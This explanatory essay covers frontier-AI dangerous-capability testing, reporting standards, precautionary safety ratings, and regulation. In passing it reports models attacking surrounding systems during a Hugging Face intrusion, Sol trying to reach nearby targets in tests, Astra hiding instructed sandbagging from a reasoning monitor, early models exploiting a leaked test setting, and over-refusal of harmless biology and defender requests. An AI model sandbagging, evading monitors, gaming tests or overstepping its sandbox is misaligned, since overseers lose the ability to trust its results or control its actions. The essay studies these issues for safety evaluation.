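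Fine-tuning doesn't guarantee an upper limit either. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that a model might perform best with strategies no human would use, so training it to imitate human examples could miss its best performance. Evaluators have to determine by experiment whether the method works in each case.

### Retesting old models and updating the tests

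A model's rating usually dates from its release, but scaffolds and benchmarks keep improving while people still use the model. The remedy is to test it again. Irregular retested GPT-5.5 when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered that the older model could already find the most severe flaws the new one had found.

Retesting an older model takes little extra work when an evaluator is already setting up a test for a newer one. It also helps show whether the newer model's higher score comes from the model or its tools. If the older model's score rises as much in the new scaffold, the tools account for the gain. Developers could retest on a schedule or whenever someone publishes a substantially better scaffold. However, retesting comes too late to influence the original release, and a developer can't recall open weights if the results are bad.

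Developers could also turn red-team discoveries into permanent tests. The Hugging Face intrusion would be a good candidate. To test the novel-attack condition for Critical, which VulnLMP does not cover, they could build a cyber range in which many agents share findings and attack a defended company.

A test that copies a red-team finding too closely becomes a poor test once the finding is widely explained online, because the next model may have been trained on those explanations. Developers may also train a model to handle one known attack without making it safer in general. Kaur recommends reporting the gap between a model's results on known attacks and on unfamiliar ones. OpenAI's test of Astra on 20 browser flaws disclosed within the previous three months suggests that testers can get around memorization by keeping the type of problem and replacing the examples.

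Even a regularly updated suite tends to cover failures people have already noticed. Kaur compared two common sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The queries came from ordinary conversations, though, and a good red-team test might reasonably look nothing like those. Kaur therefore thinks a collection of real attacks would be more useful than larger versions of the existing benchmarks.

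### What developers report

Outsiders can judge a negative result only if the developer publishes enough about it. In AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually failed to explain why their results indicated safety. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat experts on most of its biology tests, but OpenAI concluded that the model was below its High capability threshold without saying what score would have changed that conclusion. Google DeepMind published Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice biology tests without human scores for comparison. Anthropic repeatedly noted that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but Opus 4 might have dangerous capabilities itself, so a weaker model is not necessarily below the threshold.

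Stein-Perlman also suspected weak elicitation. Anthropic scored one version of Claude Sonnet at 0.21 on part of a test of AI research tasks, though METR had earlier scored the same version at 0.51. When Google DeepMind recalculated the result of its only AI research test to allow several attempts, the score rose from about 0.15 to 0.72. Stein-Perlman admits to picking the worst examples, and a score can be too low without the rating being wrong. For example, Meta's hacking tests greatly understated what models could do, but the models still weren't dangerous at hacking.

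Some of this criticism is weaker now that OpenAI publishes indicative thresholds for its biology tests, but in July 2026 it still set none for several of its hacking benchmarks.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) turns complaints like these into a reporting standard, with 28 criteria for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks. Reports should state which results would rule a capability in or out, the exact version of the model, the safeguards active during the test, the elicitation methods, the number of runs and the human baseline. They should also state what evidence would prove their conclusions wrong, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed. The standard covers only reporting, so a developer could meet every criterion with a bad test, but readers would be able to see the test's flaws.

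Three of STREAM's creators, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), then applied the standard to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* They count 23 criteria, because some of the 28 are alternatives. At least one report partly met 16 of them, and none met the other seven. The missing items included sample questions, full details of elicitation, and which results would have overturned the conclusion, all among the things a red team would most want to know. All three reports predate the standard, so the audit shows what developers chose to publish without it.

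One of its examples shows how a missing detail can mislead. In OpenAI's report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test that asked for a single correct answer. When SecureBio used its own, harder format, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The improvement did not appear in the easier format, and OpenAI had not explained how the format might affect the result.

Reports also need to give separate results for a model's capabilities and its compliance with dangerous requests. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) tested four models on chemistry questions related to weapons. OpenAI's o1 complied with 10–15% of dangerous requests, about the same as Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, but o1 scored 70–75% on the underlying knowledge and Gemini 45%. A report that covered only the finished products would make the two look similar, although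 a successful jailbreak of o1 would probably yield much better answers than one of Gemini.

Kaur extends these lists with the inputs to the formula: the detection and false-alarm rates, what counted as one trial, and how strongly the attempts were correlated. Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2 shows why the definition of a trial matters. Anthropic reported that four of 328 test prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal, but it had sampled five responses to each prompt. Readers can use this count to estimate how many prompts are dangerous, but not how often a response is dangerous.

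### Old models in the academic literature

Academic papers also have reporting problems, which affect anyone who cites them as evidence of what AI can't do. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched a database of academic papers from January 2022 to April 2026. They found 112,303 candidates and kept 18,574 that evaluated language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. They then used Epoch AI's index of general capability to compare the models in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of testing.

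Among the 12,668 papers that could be scored, the median gap was 10.45 points, larger than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about four points a year. Only 18.4% of the papers whose full text was available gave the date of testing, and only 21.2% of those on reasoning models reported whether reasoning was switched on. Yet about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general.

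The size of the gap is uncertain because Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of the testing dates. In the 746 papers that stated the date and used a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The estimated dates may be too late, or researchers who record dates may also choose newer models. The audit doesn't show that a newer model would have changed any paper's result. It covers academic papers and not system cards, so it isn't evidence that developers test the wrong models. But it is a good reason to check the model and settings before using an old failure to dispute a red team's success.

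Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist for authors. They suggest that journals enforce it and that funders require it and pay for access to current models. Most of the items would take a few minutes to fill in.

### Whether full reporting helps attackers

A complete account of a test could be dangerous. If a developer explains how it got a model to plan a cyberattack or solve a difficult step in virology, an attacker can copy the method. Even naming the tasks a model excels at may draw attention to them. Publishing the questions can also spoil the test, because they may end up in the next model's training data.

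The objection is strong for scaffolds, successful prompts and dangerous answers, but weak for most of what STREAM asks for. An attacker gains little from knowing how many attempts failed, what the token budget was, or which score would have led to a higher rating. Reed and colleagues think publishing a single sample question, redacted if necessary, would inform readers a good deal without spoiling the rest of a private test.

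McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer show any truly sensitive details to an independent body such as AISI and publish that body's statement about them. This worked reasonably well when METR reviewed the gpt-oss study, but OpenAI didn't share the thresholds it had set, so METR could not vouch for them. Readers also need to know how independent the reviewer is. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports leave out the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access to the model.

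## Classification when a capability cannot be ruled out

Developers sometimes finish testing a model without good evidence about whether it has a dangerous capability. They can then keep the lower rating until someone demonstrates the capability, or apply the stricter level until someone rules it out. The second approach is called precautionary classification. Anthropic took this approach with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI did so with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. In August 2026, OpenAI began to treat Astra as possibly Critical while still testing it.

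The case for precaution is that the two possible mistakes have different costs. Let *p* be the probability that the model has the capability, *M* the expected harm from treating a dangerous model as safe, and *S* the cost of safeguards that a harmless model didn't need. The stricter level is the better choice when

p × M > (1 − p) × S.

If *M* is 100 times *S*, this holds whenever *p* is above about 1%. If the safeguards are so costly that *M* is only four times *S*, *p* has to exceed 20%. A developer therefore needs much less evidence to justify a filter on a narrow set of biology questions than to justify stopping a training run. (The formula assumes that the safeguards work.)

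### Claude Opus 4 and ASL-3

In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic announced the release of Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, a stricter tier of safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. The threshold for ASL-3 was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 crossed this threshold, but could not rule it out as it had for earlier models. Its policy at the time required it to treat a model as over the threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below.

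Some of the evidence came from a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. According to Anthropic's system card, participants using Opus 4 scored 63% on average, about 2.5 times the 25% scored by those with only the internet. Participants using the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and Anthropic released that model under the lower tier, ASL-2. The trial assessed written plans, whereas the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues later found no significant benefit from models of the same generation.

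ASL-3 covers both misuse of a model and theft of its weights. Anthropic added classifiers that screen conversations for help with such weapons, and it paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks. To protect the weights, it required two people to approve access and limited how fast data could leave its secure systems. Because the weights are very large, stealing them under this limit would be slow, which gives staff more time to notice.

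Anthropic was cautious in its rating, but it also made the stricter level easier to reach. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had worked on the password-locked models, objected that Anthropic had weakened the ASL-3 security standard about a week before announcing that it had met the standard. The new version no longer required protection against employees who already had access to systems that process the model weights.

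### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI reasoned similarly about GPT-5.3-Codex. The model did well enough on all of OpenAI's early-warning tests for High cyber capability that OpenAI could no longer rule that capability out. But passing these tests doesn't show that a model can automate a real attack, so OpenAI also lacked definitive evidence that the model had High capability.

In response to the rating, OpenAI introduced closer monitoring and Trusted Access for Cyber, a program that places fewer restrictions on vetted security professionals. It also sent some suspicious requests to a less capable model.

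The Midas Project complained that OpenAI had left out safeguards against misaligned behavior for this release. The complaint was also a legal one, because California's SB 53 penalizes large developers that break their own frameworks. OpenAI responded that the model had not shown long-range autonomy. By that reasoning, OpenAI took precautions over hacking ability because it could not rule it out, but required evidence of autonomy before acting on it. The framework's wording may allow this, but if failure to rule out a capability is enough in one case, OpenAI needs to explain why it isn't in the other.

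### What OpenAI paused for Astra

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) was the first report that OpenAI could not rule out a Critical classification for Astra. In a statement the same day, August 7, OpenAI cited expert assessments and a few days of internal testing but gave no scores.

OpenAI's policy on Critical models had already become less strict. The first version of the Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, allowed OpenAI to continue developing only models that scored High or below after safeguards. Version 2 requires OpenAI to halt development only until it has specified adequate safeguards. Specifying safeguards is much quicker than building them, so the halt can be short, or skipped entirely if the plans are ready.

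OpenAI did pause a good deal of work, but for more than one reason:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI paused or resumed | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| After the July intrusion at Hugging Face | Paused riskier uses of its best models in research, and some training for two weeks | To secure its research systems |
| August 7 | Paused Astra work that did not meet new security requirements | It could not rule out Critical |
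| August 18 | Kept its largest planned training run on hold | To gather more evidence of alignment |
| August 28 | Restarted a large training run | The new requirements were in place |
| September 3 | Released Astra | It judged the safeguards sufficient |

OpenAI dates the two-week pause to the period after the intrusion, so the August 7 finding did not cause it. In response to that finding, OpenAI stopped only the work that did not meet the new requirements and continued other work on Astra. This was probably consistent with version 2, especially as OpenAI had not yet concluded that Astra was Critical. But someone who had read only the words "halt further development" would have expected OpenAI to stop more of the work.

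The new monitoring was more demanding. OpenAI says detectors read the model's internal activity as it produces each token. They pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. When an alert is among the most serious, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

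Before the release, OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack the surrounding systems, as its models had at Hugging Face. It gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulated environment with tempting targets nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI later added a warning to the system card that finding no failures does not show that a model is reliable, partly because models may recognize a test.

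### The evidence that Astra is Critical

By September 1 OpenAI had replaced "cannot rule out" with a finding that Astra meets the threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, describes the evidence in more detail.

In the tests on a hardened browser and operating system, Astra could run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants, search the web and read the targets' source code. OpenAI's experts could intervene for safety and check the results, but they could not suggest ideas or steer the research. The zero-day condition excludes human intervention, so these tests are much better evidence on it than OpenAI's earlier VulnLMP test, in which staff redirected the model.

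Astra broke out of the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its exploit to the official release, which took another 12 hours. The attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours. OpenAI wrote that Astra combined several flaws in that attack, but two days later it wrote in the system card that Astra found several and used one to complete the exploit.

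Results on the public benchmark ExploitBench are less convincing. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used it to run its own code. An attacker could do the same, but this result does not show that Astra can find new flaws.

OpenAI also retired VulnLMP without publishing a result for Astra, so the test that kept Sol below Critical still has no positive control.

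Irregular found less than OpenAI did. Astra solved 86 of 226 FrontierCyber challenges, or 38%, and some of its attacks used zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases. On longer attack scenarios, its average success rate was 59%, more than double Sol's. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven Elite challenges.

Unlike in the usual dispute, the developer got more out of the model than the outside tester did. The two results are compatible. Irregular used different targets and gave Astra no access to the public internet, and even a model with a 20% chance of solving each Elite challenge would fail all seven about 21% of the time. Irregular's failures don't invalidate OpenAI's working exploits, but they leave some doubt about whether Astra can attack "many" hardened systems, as the threshold requires, since OpenAI's expert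 tests covered only two.

In November OpenAI also rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws within limits that researchers set. At first, only a small number of approved customers could use it (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*). Critical is the top of OpenAI's scale, so the rating can't show how much better GPT-6 Cyber is at hacking than Astra.

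### The unfinished framework

On August 18 OpenAI promised to revise the framework, which Axios pointed out dates mostly from 2023. Three months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's safeguards: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and monitoring for internal use, and protections against misuse after release. The document covers much of what OpenAI had said the revision would add, but it describes current practice. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the framework by early December 2026, so the Critical threshold still depends on undefined words such as "many" and "novel".

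### Ruling out the highest level in biology

In biology, OpenAI and Anthropic have both been cautious about the lower threshold while continuing to rule out the higher one.

OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology as a precaution because the model passed three of the four relevant tests. It passed one of them only because counting refusals as correct answers raised its score on practical laboratory knowledge from 63% to 90%, above the 80% threshold.

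To rule out Critical, which concerns help for experts making new threats or a model that completes the whole process alone, OpenAI used four prediction tasks:

| What the model had to predict | Indicative threshold | Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|
| Whether altered virus shells will package their DNA | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| How mutations change a human protein's function | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Which animals' cells three bat coronaviruses can enter | 0.75 | 0.45 |
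| Which mutations will appear as a bacterial virus evolves (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

OpenAI acknowledges that the last three thresholds were difficult to set. It based them partly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. The tasks are only stand-ins for designing a pathogen, and a model might help an expert in ways the tasks don't measure.

OpenAI had just retired two other tests for Critical. In one, models had to pick out the proteins that would bind to a target without being told how many there were. Some early versions of the model worked out that there was only one, because a setting in the test environment had "single_true" in its name. Astra scored 0% on this test while the weaker Sol scored 7.6%, which is another reason to distrust the test.

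Low scores may also become harder to trust because Astra is better than Sol at hiding sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught less than 11% of the answers Astra had spoiled. The same monitor caught nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch covert sandbagging. These tests weaken any rating that depends on a model's failures, though they don't show that Astra sandbags without instructions.

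Anthropic made a similar judgment in November 2026, when it concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher biology threshold, which concerns novel chemical and biological weapons. It was already treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold, which concerns known weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in capability in advance.

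The results of hacking tests give some support to that doubt. They show how a test can correctly rule out a capability in one model and still give very little warning about the next. OpenAI tested Sol and Astra on 22 targets similar to software in its own systems, almost all of which had flaws that were not yet public. Sol broke into one and Astra into ten. OpenAI had published Sol's High rating on July 9, only 29 days before it announced that it could not rule out Critical for Astra.

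Anthropic could have applied the stricter level to Mythos 5.2 anyway. But safeguards against novel weapons would probably have to restrict advanced research by experts, most of it legitimate, so an unnecessary restriction would do more harm than at the lower threshold (*S* in the formula is larger). The harm from a novel pathogen could be larger too, so without an estimate of how likely the capability is, it is hard to say whether the stricter level would be justified.

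### Who can overturn a classification

Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic decide their own models' safety classifications, so an outside red team with contrary evidence can change a classification only by persuading them.

It is also uncertain how OpenAI now staffs this work. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. But OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

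*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 companies' policies on 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest overall at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the group's best practice on every criterion would score 54%.

Red-teaming was one of the weakest areas. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, which the review assesses largely through open-ended red-teaming. Their policies mostly cover dangers they have already listed, so they may have no set procedure for a red-team finding outside those categories.

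The policies also leave it unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. The median score for having an executive responsible for risk was 0%, although Anthropic scored 75%. Seven of the 12 companies scored 0% on involving internal auditors.

These scores measure written commitments, so a company may do more than its policy promises. OpenAI, for example, has repeatedly brought in Irregular and SecureBio, but it can stop without breaking a promise. Stelling and colleagues found that most policies use phrases like "may consider" even for major steps such as pausing development.

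### What European and Californian rules require

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. They can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which is voluntary. SB 53 is binding on large developers in California, but asks less of them on testing:

| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | Use state-of-the-art methods that match the skill of likely attackers, and guard against sandbagging | No specific standard |
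| Outside evaluators | Use qualified independent evaluators, with exceptions for models similar to ones already judged safe and for companies that can't find any | Disclose how far outside evaluators were involved |
| New evidence | Update the model's risk report if there is reason to think its justification no longer holds | Explain when the framework will change, and report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days |

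The code also calls for companies to leave a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and to allow for the possibility that tests understated the model's capabilities. This is the closest that either set of rules comes to requiring precaution. Suppose an outside team doubles a model's hacking performance with a better scaffold. A company that has signed the code may have to revise its report, because its argument for releasing the model may have relied on the lower score. Under SB 53, the same result would not by itself require a new assessment unless the company's own framework called for one.

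Neither set of rules lets an outside evaluator assign a new rating. But the AI Act allows the European Commission to run its own evaluation of a model and, if necessary, make a company restrict or withdraw it, which could matter more than the rating.

SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, although Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The rule may encourage companies to write vague frameworks, because precise thresholds are easier to enforce than phrases like "as appropriate." The argument over GPT-5.3-Codex depended on a similar question of wording.

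### The bills before Congress

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three US proposals pending on December 4, 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

Only the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

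A requirement for approval before release would not cover cases like the Hugging Face intrusion, because OpenAI never intended to release the model that carried out most of the intrusion. Evaluators inside the company could have examined that model during development if the law gave them access to internal models. They could also see the scores that the company had privately decided would change a rating, which METR could not see when it reviewed the gpt-oss study. Their usefulness would still depend on having the time, computing power and skill to elicit more from a model than the company's own staff could.

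### The costs of precaution

Astra's delay was modest. OpenAI released the model 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out Critical, although it had paused some training before then and was still holding back some smaller experiments in September. Monitoring, unlike the delay, is a continuing expense.

Safeguards can also block defenders, whose job includes finding and testing flaws, because their requests can look just like an attacker's. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates from the leading models. OpenAI responded with a more permissive model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, and added two tiers of access for approved defenders. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes the tiers as a way to match capabilities to defenders' work.

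Vetting helps established security companies most. A volunteer who maintains a small open-source program may need access just as much but wait longer for approval. When Astra came out, only a small group of testers could use its advanced hacking abilities. If attackers can get similar abilities from another company's model, every week that defenders can't use Astra leaves open flaws they might have fixed. That harm should be counted in *S*, and it makes precaution in cybersecurity harder to justify than the delay alone suggests.

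Other users lose some access as well. OpenAI warned that Astra's safety checks could interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to hacking. In OpenAI's tests, Astra wrongly refused 2.2% of harmless biology requests, up from 1.1% for Sol.

Classifying models as a precaution also makes an already broad label such as High less informative, because a reader who sees only the rating can't tell whether the developer demonstrated the capability or merely failed to rule it out. OpenAI made this distinction for Astra in August and September, and publishing it beside every rating would take little effort.

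Once the stricter safeguards are in place, a developer also has less reason to find out whether the model needed them. OpenAI has said that further laboratory studies might change the High biology ratings of both GPT-5.6 and Astra. But a developer that has already accepted the stricter level has less reason to run weak tests, because it no longer needs a low score to release the model.
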